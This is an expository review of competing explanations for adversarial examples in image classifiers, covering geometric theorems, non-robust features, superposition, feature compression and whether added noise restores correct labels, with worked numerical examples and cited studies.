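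Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions. The most robust network's regions still had around 250 dimensions by the main measure, but some random samples from its smallest regions were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer. Samples from an ordinary network looked like noise.

The correlation is clear, but it is uncertain which property explains the other. Salvatore and colleagues sample a region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network is 90% confident. If small changes easily sway the network, the sample moves only a short distance and remains almost pure noise, which has nearly as many dimensions as there are pixels. A high measured dimension may therefore result from the vulnerability it is supposed to explain.

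Their mathematical model also predicts larger perturbations than those that fool real networks. It treats the class region as an ellipsoid in the CIFAR-10 space, and the average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gains dimensions. A squared distance of 50 is still a change of length 7, or about 33 grey levels per pixel value, which anyone would notice.

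### Concentration of measure

In some high-dimensional spaces, even a small set of errors is close to nearly every point. This follows from concentration of measure, which means that almost all the volume of such a space lies near any set that occupies a fair share of it. For example, on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, nearly all the surface lies within a few multiples of 1/√d of any equator.

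Suppose a classifier of points on this sphere is wrong on 1% of them. The errors are furthest from the other points if they form a single round cap. Even then, the edge of the cap is only about 2.33/√d from the equator, so half of all points are within that distance of an error. With 3,072 dimensions, the distance is 0.04. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only doubles this distance. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues studied classes on two concentric spheres. For those classes, this geometry makes nearby errors unavoidable unless the classifier is almost perfect.

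Shafahi and colleagues (2018) extended the argument to classifiers that make no errors at all. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate the theorem for images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. If a classifier assigns less than half of that space to a class, then a random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε, with probability at least

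1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the highest density of the class, relative to images spread evenly over the whole space. If the class is itself spread evenly, U is 1, and an ε of 1 gives a probability above 99%. On a 224 by 224 colour image, a perturbation of length 1 changes each value by about two thirds of a grey level.

The theorem covers every possible classifier, so human vision seems to be a counterexample. People sort the same photographs into the same classes, and the perturbations that fool networks seldom fool them. Either people have adversarial examples that nobody has found, or photographs don't meet the theorem's assumptions. The first is conceivable, because nobody can compute the gradient of a brain to search for such examples, and *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) reports that perturbations made for image models also affect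 people. But an effect on people's judgements is much weaker than the near-total failure the theorem would predict.

The second possibility has more direct support. Photographs of one class occupy a tiny part of the space, which makes U enormous, whereas images spread evenly through the space would look like static. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the size of that part by fitting a box around all the images of a class, aligned with the directions in which they vary most. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average volume of the box was about e^(−0.80n), where n is the number of pixel values. At 96 by 96, the exponent was −2.91n.

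With the first of these figures, the theorem gives no guarantee for perturbations smaller than about half the full pixel range per value. The estimate is rough, because each class had only 300 original photographs and the researchers generated the other images by flipping, rotating and otherwise altering them. But small adversarial perturbations fall so far below that threshold that a better estimate would be unlikely to extend the guarantee to them.

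This doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists. Pal and colleagues, whose work Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues build on, proved that robustness requires at least one class to be concentrated in an exponentially small volume. The classes must also be far enough apart, which is much harder to check for photographs. Concentration of measure therefore doesn't settle whether a robust classifier is possible for real images.

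### Networks with random weights

Vulnerability can also come from the network itself. One example is a linear classifier whose d weights are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 1. Its score for an image is typically about as large as the length of the image vector, because the weights don't tend to line up with the image. The gradient has a length of about √d, so an attacker who follows it can reverse the sign of the score with a perturbation of about 1/√d of the image vector's length, or about 1/388 for a 224 by 224 colour image.

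A series of papers has shown that small perturbations can also fool deep networks before training, when their weights are still random. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) reports that the earlier results covered fully connected networks, first those whose layers become narrower and then those of any width. It extends these results to convolutional networks, the usual design for images, which apply the same small set of weights at every position.

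Daniely's proof uses rotations. Random weights have no preferred direction, and rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights, which gives an equally likely network. In the simplest case, the output is positive for half of all rotations of the input and negative for the other half. Concentration of measure applies to the set of rotations, so a very small rotation is almost always enough to change the sign. The evenness assumption here applies to the weights, which engineers do draw at random, and the image can be anything. The proof doesn't show how to find the perturbation.

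Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, supply one. They show that, with probability at least 95%, a single gradient step reverses the answer, and for typical images its length is of the order of 1/√d of the image's length. A simplified version of the argument has three parts:

- The output is at most some constant a in size.
- The length of the gradient at the image is at least a constant C.
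- Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient therefore has length at least 2C/3 throughout that region. Following it for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output's sign must flip.

The theorem requires a fixed number of layers and limits how fast they can widen. It also excludes the rectified linear unit, which has a sharp corner at zero, but covers smooth versions of it. The theorem needs some limit on depth because very deep random networks can compute an almost constant function, whose output no small perturbation can change.

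An untrained network has not learned to classify images, so these theorems concern instability rather than error. They show that a network of ordinary design is unstable before it has seen any data. They cannot show that it stays unstable after training, because training makes the weights depend on the images, and adversarial training has been shown to move the boundary away from them. The theorems do change the question about training to why it fails to remove the initial instability.

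### What training leaves untouched

In one simple case, the answer is that ordinary training never acts on the relevant weights. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) analysed it in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. Suppose that every training image lies in a flat subspace with k dimensions, where k is much smaller than d. The network has m hidden units and computes

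f(x) = u₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + u_m max(0, w_m·x)

Each w is a list of d weights, which training adjusts while the output weights u stay fixed. For any training image x, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is a multiple of x, so every update lies within the subspace. The part of each w at right angles to the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value however long training continues.

These leftover parts have no effect on images in the subspace, so neither the training loss nor a test on similar images can reveal them, but an attacker can still use them. With a common choice of starting values (weights of variance 1/d and output weights of ±1/√m) and half of the hidden units active, the part of the gradient at right angles to the subspace has a length of about 0.7. If the network gives an image a score of 3, which corresponds to 95% confidence, a perturbation of length 3/0.7,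 or about 4.3, brings the score to zero. On a 224 by 224 colour image, that is an average of less than three grey levels per value.

Setting the parts of the weights outside the subspace to zero would change none of the network's answers on the data and would remove every attack at right angles to the subspace. Gradient descent doesn't do this on its own, because it wouldn't lower the loss. Melamed and colleagues proved that smaller starting weights and a penalty on large weights each improve robustness. The penalty shrinks all the weights a little at each step, and training on the data restores only the part within the subspace.

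Real photographs don't lie in a flat subspace, and sensor noise gives them at least some variation in every direction. The result also doesn't explain attacks within the subspace. It still provides the clearest mechanism available, and a firmer basis for the steep off-surface gradients that Shamir and colleagues describe.

Training can also produce a fragile solution even when it adjusts all the relevant weights. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Ohad Shamir, 2022) studied two-layer networks trained on images nearly at right angles to one another. Gradient descent tends towards solutions that separate the training data with small weights, but the boundary can still lie close to the images.

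Suppose a linear classifier must score 1,000 training images +1 or −1 according to their class, and the images all have length L and are exactly at right angles to each other. The smallest weights that achieve this combine all 1,000 images and put the boundary L/√1,000, or 0.03L, from each image. The images are 1.41L apart, so a classifier that assigns each input the class of the nearest training image would keep its boundary 0.71L away. Vardi and colleagues proved that gradient descent leads two-layer networks to similarly fragile solutions, even where a much more robust network of the same kind fits the data.

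In *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) constructed classification problems for which training a network of any fixed size gives an inaccurate or unstable result, although accurate and stable networks exist. The stable networks must vary in size with the problem's data, so a procedure that fixes the size in advance misses them. The theorem shows that training may not find a good network even when one exists, but because it relies on specially constructed problems, it gives little indication of how often photographs pose the same difficulty.

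### Larger inputs, more data and added noise

The accounts make different predictions about changes that an engineer could try.

| Account | Larger inputs | More training images | Noise added during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare pockets | No clear prediction | Little help, as images rarely land in pockets | Little help, as noise rarely lands in pockets |
| Boundary tilting | No effect by themselves | Less overfitting and less tilt | Less tilt, as noise adds variation in flat directions |
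| Dimpled manifold | More directions off the surface | Little help off the surface | Deeper dimples |
| Concentration of measure | Smaller changes per pixel suffice | Help only if errors become extremely rare | Help only if errors become extremely rare |
| Random weights | Smaller changes per pixel suffice | No prediction | No prediction |
| Untouched weights | More untouched directions | No help within the same subspace | Training now acts on the leftover weights |

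The evidence on whether larger inputs are easier to attack is mixed. Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits were no easier to attack, but enlarging a digit adds no new detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large photographs to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and trained separate networks at each size. For one adversarially trained network on the seed photographs, the typical change per value needed to fool it on 90% of images fell from 6.6 grey levels at the smallest size to 1.2 at the largest. The total length of the perturbation changed much less, from about 2.9 at the smallest size to 3.2 at the largest, with a dip to 1.8 at 128 by 128.

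The theorems on random weights and concentration predict roughly this pattern. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found the same general trend across several designs and defences, but they did not establish whether it comes from the geometry of the data or from the networks. Their measurements of class volume make the purely geometric explanation less likely.

More data may help, but Daniely cites work by Schmidt and colleagues showing that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. In the case that Vardi and colleagues analysed, extra images can even reduce robustness. The boundary in the linear example moves closer to the images as their number grows, as long as they remain nearly at right angles to one another.

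Several of the accounts support training with noise. Shamir and colleagues expect this training to deepen the dimples because random noise points mostly off the image surface. In the subspace case, noisy images leave the subspace, so the leftover weights then affect the loss and training can reduce them.

The effect of adding noise to an adversarial image depends on the region around it. If the image sits in a small pocket of misclassified images, noise should move it out and restore the correct answer. But if it has crossed a broad, nearly flat boundary, symmetric noise will leave it on the wrong side more than half the time.

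## Whether the features a network learns are the cause

The position of a decision boundary depends on geometry, training and which patterns the network responds to. Some researchers look for the cause of adversarial examples in those patterns. They suggest that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the class, that networks store too many patterns in too few dimensions, or that networks use only a small part of the difference between classes.

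### Useful patterns that people can't see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks are vulnerable because they respond to patterns that help them classify new images correctly. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses any pattern that helps predict the label, even one people can't see. An attacker can reverse a faint pattern without visibly changing the picture.

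Their definitions cover two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive.
- A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for every image.
- A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can make the average negative.

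Suppose each image consists of two independent, normally distributed measurements. Brightness averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A faint texture averages +0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Brightness alone gives the right class 84% of the time, and texture alone 98%. The most accurate classifier computes brightness + 400 × texture and is right 98.7% of the time.

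An attacker who can make changes of length up to 0.02 can lower the average of y·f(x) only from 0.71 to 0.69 for brightness, but from 0.89 to −0.89 for texture. Brightness is therefore a robust feature and texture is a non-robust one. A typical image scores 1 + 4 = 5, and lowering its texture by 0.0125 brings the score to zero. Fooling a classifier that used only brightness would take a change of 1, 80 times as large, but that classifier would get 16% of clean images wrong.

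This boundary is tilted like those Tanay and Griffin attributed to overfitting. But here the faint direction carries real information about the class, so more training data would not remove the tilt.

### Learning from apparently wrong labels

To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each training image, they chose a new class and computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify the image as that class. They then labelled the altered image with the new class, so an image that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on the altered images and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

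| Training images | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean images from a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial images, new label determined by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because every dog in its training images might be labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible shapes would then classify clean dogs as cats, so it could do well on clean images only by learning from the perturbations.

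In the random-label version, a little information could also have leaked into the visible features. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage in a reply cited by Ilyas and colleagues, and found that it could account for only a small amount of accuracy. In the fixed-label version, the visible features point to the wrong class, so relying on them would lower accuracy. The experiment is strong evidence that at least some perturbations contain patterns that also occur in clean images of the target class.

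Not all adversarial perturbations contain useful features. In another reply that Ilyas and colleagues cite, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify clean images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. Useful features are therefore one source of adversarial examples, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that there may be others.

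The useful patterns may also be more closely related to what people recognise than they appear. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes dataset artefacts, which are unrelated to anything a person would recognise, from faint patterns entangled with visible ones. A perturbation that contains only the faint part of a recognisable pattern could look like noise.

### Where the account did not extend

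If vulnerability comes from the data, removing the non-robust features from the training images should produce robust networks without adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues tested this too. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the training image. Ordinary training on the resulting images produced a network with good accuracy and substantial robust accuracy. When they used an ordinary network to make the images, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

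Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested such "robust" datasets with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. One network trained on such a dataset had a robust accuracy of only 12.37% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4/255. They also found that the result depends heavily on whether training includes randomly altered copies of the images. Filtering the data seems to help a little, but far less than adversarial training does.

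Li and colleagues also asked whether non-robust features are useful when networks train without labels. They trained networks on three such tasks: matching two altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then added a simple linear classifier to each network and compared its accuracy with that of the same method trained on ordinary images.

When images from Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, contained only non-robust features, a network given ordinary supervised training kept 65% of its usual accuracy, one trained to remove noise kept 14%, and one trained to match altered copies kept 7%. With images that contained only robust features, the networks kept 88%, 86% and 78%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning rather than real features.

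That conclusion is too strong as a reply to Ilyas and colleagues, who claimed only that these features help to predict labels. A pattern that hardly changes any pixel does little to help a network fill in missing patches. The results do show that a pattern's presence in the data isn't enough to make a network vulnerable to it. The pattern must also help the network with its training task.

### Too many features in too few dimensions

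Another explanation starts from how a network stores features. Each hidden layer turns an image into a list of numbers, its activations, and researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A layer with n numbers has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. It can represent more than n features if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap makes features interfere, but the interference is usually small if few features are present in any one image.

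Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Place their directions at 120° to one another:

v₁ = (1, 0),  v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87),  v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the layer stores a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃. The next layer measures feature 1 by projecting this sum onto v₁, which gives

a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃

When only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A rectified linear unit sets the negative readings to zero, so the layer recovers all three strengths exactly.

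Suppose the network detects feature 1 whenever its reading is above 0.5. An attacker lowers feature 1 from 1 to 0.6 and raises the other two from 0 to 0.2. Feature 1 is still above 0.5, but its reading is now 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the network misses it. The perturbation has a length of 0.49. If each feature had its own dimension, the attacker would have to lower feature 1 by 0.6 to get the same reading.

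When k feature directions are spread evenly over n dimensions, interference shortens the perturbation needed by a factor of √(k/n). This factor is 1.2 in the example and 2.2 for 100 features in 20 dimensions. Both are far too small to explain why a change of less than one grey level can fool an ImageNet network, so the effect would have to build up over many layers or involve a very large number of features.

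Interference also doesn't always cause errors. If the network in the example chose the feature with the largest reading, the overlaps wouldn't change its choice, because the difference between any two readings is 1.5 times the difference between the true strengths. Whether interference causes errors depends on how the features are arranged and how the next layer uses them, as well as on how many there are.

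### Evidence from toy models and ResNet18

Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition might cause adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer four lines of evidence that it does.

The first is a theoretical argument that superposition could explain six known facts about adversarial examples, including why perturbations look like noise and why networks can learn from apparently mislabelled images. On this account, a perturbation activates many unrelated features that happen to interfere with the target, so it looks like a jumble to a person. The argument shows that superposition is a possible explanation, but other explanations also fit several of the same facts.

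The second line of evidence comes from small artificial networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Gorton and Lewis controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was present, since these networks store more features when each one is rarer. They trained 30 networks and attacked them with perturbations 10% as long as a typical input. The attacks generally caused larger reconstruction errors in networks with more superposition, but vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

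This is an intervention, but an indirect one, because making features rarer also changes the inputs the networks are tested on. Gorton and Lewis argue that this side effect should make the networks look more robust, so it would hide the relationship rather than create it.

For the third line, they trained the same small networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. The networks became more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. Many were also more robust than expected from their remaining superposition, so adversarial training must have changed something besides superposition.

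The fourth line of evidence comes from ResNet18, a standard image classifier. Gorton and Lewis compared versions that other researchers had trained adversarially with different perturbation budgets. Nobody can count the true features of such a network, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Reconstruction was more accurate for the more robust networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition.

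Adversarial examples also activated more dictionary entries. In the last group of layers, the average number rose from 126 for clean images to 351 under an iterative attack, but only to 128 under a one-step attack. The extra entries could be a result of the misclassification rather than its cause.

In the toy models, Gorton and Lewis changed superposition and observed an effect on robustness. In ResNet18, they could only compare an indirect measure of superposition across networks with different robustness. They acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition in a real network and so could not measure how much it affects robustness.

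### Later tests of superposition

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction with a different measure in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They also used a sparse autoencoder, but calculated how evenly the total activation is spread over its dictionary entries. Four entries with equal shares count as four effective features, while one entry with 97% and three with 1% each count as about 1.2. Dividing the number of effective features by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition.

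Adversarial training raised the number of effective features to as much as twice its original value on tasks with two classes, but lowered it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the later layers gained up to four times as many.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Gorton and Lewis, whose networks learned the much harder ImageNet task, where Bereska and colleagues would expect a reduction. But they do show that less superposition doesn't always mean more robustness. Both studies depend on how well a sparse autoencoder recovers a network's features, and more features need not mean more harmful interference.

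In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) changed the number of dimensions directly. They passed the information through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. In their artificial task, each input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence, so it can be recalculated after any perturbation.

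The attacks followed the directions that the theory predicts. The perturbations that projected gradient descent found had a cosine similarity to the calculated best perturbations of 0.97 for two dimensions and six classes, and 0.92 for 30 dimensions and 90 classes. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and random directions score about 0. In this task, superposition was enough to create the vulnerability. Giving the layer as many dimensions as classes removed both the superposition and the vulnerability, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples.

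Stevinson and colleagues then added a narrow layer to vision transformers, a common type of image classifier. They used the overlaps between class directions in the last layer to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Ordinary networks usually have far more than ten dimensions at this point in the network, although strong penalties on large weights can leave most of them almost unused.

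The narrowest networks also classified poorly, with 58.7% clean accuracy compared with 89.3% for those with ten dimensions. The correlation concerns which classes an attack disturbs, not how small a perturbation can be and still succeed. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and their evidence supports no stronger claim.

### Why attacks transfer between networks

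Adversarial perturbations made for one network often fool others, which would be unlikely if they exploited only accidents of that network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this transfer to shared features. Networks trained on similar images learn many of the same useful patterns, so a perturbation that reverses one of these patterns affects every network that learned it.

They tested this with the apparently mislabelled images whose new labels depended on the true class. They made the perturbations with a ResNet-50 and trained five other network designs on the resulting images. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that had learned more from these images, as measured by accuracy on clean ones. Nakkiran's unlearnable perturbations fit the same pattern, because he had constructed them not to transfer.

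Stevinson and colleagues offer another reason why networks might respond to the same perturbation in the same way. In their artificial task, the data determined how a network arranged its features. When inputs were independent, each training run produced a different arrangement, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes' inputs tended to occur together in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single cyclic pattern linked all the classes, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. Rotating an entire arrangement does not change the best attack directions, because the angles between features stay the same.

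These explanations are compatible, since shared data can lead networks to use the same patterns and to arrange them in similar ways. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained on different tasks, even when the design was the same. Both explanations can account for this, because a different task can change both the features a network learns and their arrangement.

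### Using too little of the difference between classes

In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) compare networks with the most robust classifier possible for the same data. They argue that the gap between the effects of random noise and worst-case perturbations can't explain why networks are fragile, because even an optimal classifier has such a gap. An explanation has to show why worst-case perturbations affect networks so much more than they affect the optimal classifier.

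Their simplest theorem considers d training points in d dimensions. Each point is its own class, and each coordinate is drawn independently from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. Any two points are about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that chooses the nearest training point withstands any perturbation shorter than about half that distance. In 10,000 dimensions, half the distance is about 71.

The theorem assumes that the network gives a score of exactly 1 to the correct class of each training point and 0 to all the others. The proof treats the network as linear, and the argument runs as follows:

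- The score for one class must be zero on the other d − 1 points, so its weights must be at right angles to all of them.
- In d dimensions, only one direction is at right angles to d − 1 such points.
- The score therefore depends only on the part of the input along that direction, which typically has a length of about 1, while the whole input has a length of about √d.

An attacker only has to change that small part, so a perturbation a few units long is enough however large d is. The network is roughly 1/√d as robust as the nearest-point classifier. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression, because the network uses only a small part of the difference between classes. They prove a similar result for 2^d points in two classes.

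For nonlinear networks they use a more general relation. Let θ be the angle between the direction that most quickly changes the difference between two class scores and the direction from an image to the nearest image of the other class. If the score changes at a steady rate, then

network's tolerance ≈ |cos θ| × optimal classifier's tolerance

The result is again about 1/√d if these directions are random and unrelated. But training is supposed to align the network with the difference between classes, so assuming the directions are unrelated assumes much of what needs explaining.

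Most of the numerical checks use very small problems. For 18 trained linear networks with 12 input dimensions, the theory predicted an average ratio of 0.33, and the measured average was 0.36. For nonlinear networks with 17 inputs, the predicted and measured ratios were both about 0.15. Gao and colleagues then made a comparison image for each of five handwritten 7s by erasing part of the digit until a network classified it as a 1. The prediction was within 0.1 of the measured ratio for four of the digits, but for the fifth the predicted ratio was 0.35 and the measured ratio was 0.82.

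On ImageNet, they tested four photographs of English springer spaniels against the closest photographs of Afghan hounds. The predicted ratios ranged from 0.035 to 0.081 and the measured ones from 0.061 to 0.083. All four perturbations had almost the same length, between 5.80 and 5.87, which may reflect the settings of the attack rather than the true distance to the boundary. The nearest photograph in a dataset is also a poor guide to how large a perturbation an optimal classifier could withstand, because there could be a much closer image that a person would call an Afghan hound.

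These checks support the relation with cos θ better than they support the figure of 1/√d, which would be about 0.003 for a 224 by 224 colour image. The title of the 2026 conference version still calls compression "the root cause", but Gao and colleagues also published a short abstract that year with a more cautious title, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*.

### One fact or several causes

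Feature compression and non-robust features can describe the same classifier. In the example with brightness and texture, the class averages are a distance of 2 apart, almost entirely in brightness, while the score changes fastest along texture. The cosine of the angle between the line joining the averages and the direction in which the score changes fastest is 0.0125. Multiplying this by 1, the distance from a typical image to the midpoint, gives 0.0125, the size of the perturbation that fooled the classifier. The classifier relies on texture because texture is useful, and the angle measures how vulnerable this makes it.

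Superposition is a separate possible cause. The brightness and texture classifier has two dimensions for its two features, so it has no superposition, yet it is still vulnerable. In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, the same inputs produce adversarial examples in a narrow network but not in a wide enough one, so the vulnerability doesn't come from the data alone. The explanations are compatible unless one of them is meant to be the whole cause.

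Researchers have not agreed on how much each contributes in real image classifiers, or on whether they are the main causes. Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the primary cause, while Stevinson and colleagues expect several causes to act together and their importance to vary between networks.

An experiment that varied the data and the network independently could help to separate the effects of non-robust features and superposition. Researchers could generate datasets of artificial images with visible, unrelated class features, add a faint but predictive texture to half of the datasets, and train narrow and wide networks on each. They would need to compare networks with equal clean accuracy and measure the smallest perturbation that fools each one. If non-robust features matter most, adding the texture should make even the wide networks much easier to fool.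 If superposition matters most, the narrow networks should be easier to fool even without the texture. Measuring cos θ in every network would show whether feature compression predicts vulnerability in both cases, as it should if it describes a common result rather than a rival cause.

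## Whether added noise restores the correct label of an adversarial image

The case for protection by cameras, and by noise added on purpose, rests on a chain of premises:

1. An adversarial perturbation depends on finely tuned pixel values.
2. Printing and photographing an image disturb those values as random noise does.
3. The disturbance removes the perturbation's effect but spares the true content of the picture.
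4. The attacker cannot prepare for the disturbance. Printing and photographing therefore protect a classifier.
5. Noise that an engineer adds on purpose would protect it too.

Premise 1 is the easiest to test because the test needs no printer or camera. A researcher adds random noise to an adversarial image on a computer and checks whether the network gives the correct label again. If the perturbation depends on exact pixel values, a little noise should restore the correct label. The result also depends on how far the attack moved the image past the decision boundary and on the shape of the boundary there.

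### Noise at a flat boundary

Suppose an attack has moved an image across a flat boundary to a point at distance s on the wrong side. As with a clean image, Gaussian noise of σ per value moves it along the perpendicular by a Gaussian amount with the same standard deviation. The image returns to the correct class only if this movement is towards the boundary and longer than s, so

probability of return = Φ(−s/σ)

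where Φ(z) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Distance past the boundary | Probability of return |
|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 46% |
| 0.5σ | 31% |
| σ | 16% |
| 2σ | 2.3% |
| 3σ | 0.1% |

Stronger noise raises the probability that the image gets its correct label toward one half, but never above it. A majority vote over many noisy copies makes the correct label less likely, because most copies are still misclassified.

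A small overshoot matters much more in a large image. Suppose the noise has the same total length as the perturbation, and the attack has moved the image past the boundary by 1% of that length. For a digit of 784 pixels, the overshoot is 0.28σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, and the noise moves the digit back across the boundary 39% of the time. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, the overshoot is 3.9σ, and the noise moves the photograph back about 5 times in 100,000.

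Noise can restore the correct label of most adversarial images only if the wrong class's region is narrow or the boundary curves around it. For example, suppose the wrong class fills a thin layer with the correct class on both sides. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ equal to the layer's thickness moves an image from the middle of the layer into the correct class 62% of the time.

Even a very slight curve in the boundary can have a larger effect. If a CIFAR-10 image is 0.05 past a flat boundary, noise of 0.03 per value returns it to the correct class 5% of the time. If the wrong class is instead a ball of radius 14, the same noise returns the image 95% of the time, because the ball's surface curves away slightly in each of the 3,072 dimensions and noise moves the image in all of them at once. The curve also makes noise less likely to change the label of a clean image. For a clean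 image 0.05 outside the boundary, noise would change the label 5% of the time if the boundary were flat, but less than once in a million times if the wrong class were the ball.

A radius of 14 is 280 times the distance from the image to the boundary, so a two-dimensional slice near the image would look straight. However, Ford and colleagues found that error rates on clean images with added noise mostly fit a flat boundary, so experiments on adversarial images are needed to show whether such curves are common.

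### Adversarial digits and photographs in noise

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, initially assumed that adversarial images sit in small "blind-spots" and hoped that noise would move them out. In an early test, they added Gaussian noise of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the input and every hidden layer of a small convolutional network, and averaged its predictions over 20 runs. This corrected more than 35% of adversarial MNIST digits and only slightly reduced accuracy on clean ones.

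Blurring the digits worked better than adding noise. A blur 11 pixels wide corrected 56% of the adversarial digits but raised the error rate on clean digits from 0.9% to 4.0%. Neither method brought accuracy on adversarial digits close to accuracy on clean ones, and Gu and Rigazio concluded that the blind spots are relatively large.

In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) compared the strength of the noise with that of the perturbation. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers and tested 100 noisy copies of each image at every noise level. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the perturbation to move all the images out of the wrong class, especially on ImageNet. The clean originals were much more stable.

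One of the three was a linear digit classifier, whose boundaries are flat. Weak noise restored the correct label of more adversarial images for this classifier than for a convolutional network, but strong noise restored fewer. The limit of one half would produce this pattern. On ImageNet, noise with about the same variance as the perturbation usually changed the label of either all 100 copies of an image or none. Where every copy of an adversarial image changed label, the boundary can't have been flat.

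The highest recovery rates come from *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020). Two standard attacks, tuned to find very small perturbations, reduced accuracy to 0%. Dziedzic and Krishnan then altered the images in several ways, including adding random noise, removing fine detail and reducing the number of colours. The best setting restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, compared with 93.6% and 76.1% on clean images. If the decision boundary were flat, noise could have restored the correct label for at most half of the images.

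Dziedzic and Krishnan also measured how sharply the network's confidence curves around each image, and found that the curvature was on average about ten times higher at adversarial images than at the originals. This suggests that the network behaves differently around the two kinds of image, although the curvature of the confidence isn't the same as that of the boundary.

Adversarial images are more sensitive to noise than clean ones, even when they lie farther from the nearest decision boundary. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) measured an average distance to that boundary of 0.37 for adversarial CIFAR-10 images and 0.27 for clean ones. If all boundaries were flat, the clean images should have changed label more readily. But Roth and colleagues found that the correct class tends to surround an adversarial image on many sides, in a shape they call an "adversarial cone".

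### The recovery window

Dziedzic and Krishnan added increasing levels of noise to an adversarial ImageNet photograph and took 100 predictions at each level. The network kept predicting the adversarial label under weak noise, but predicted the correct label under moderate noise, a range they call the "recovery window". Under strong noise, it predicted a different wrong label because the noise had damaged the content of the picture.

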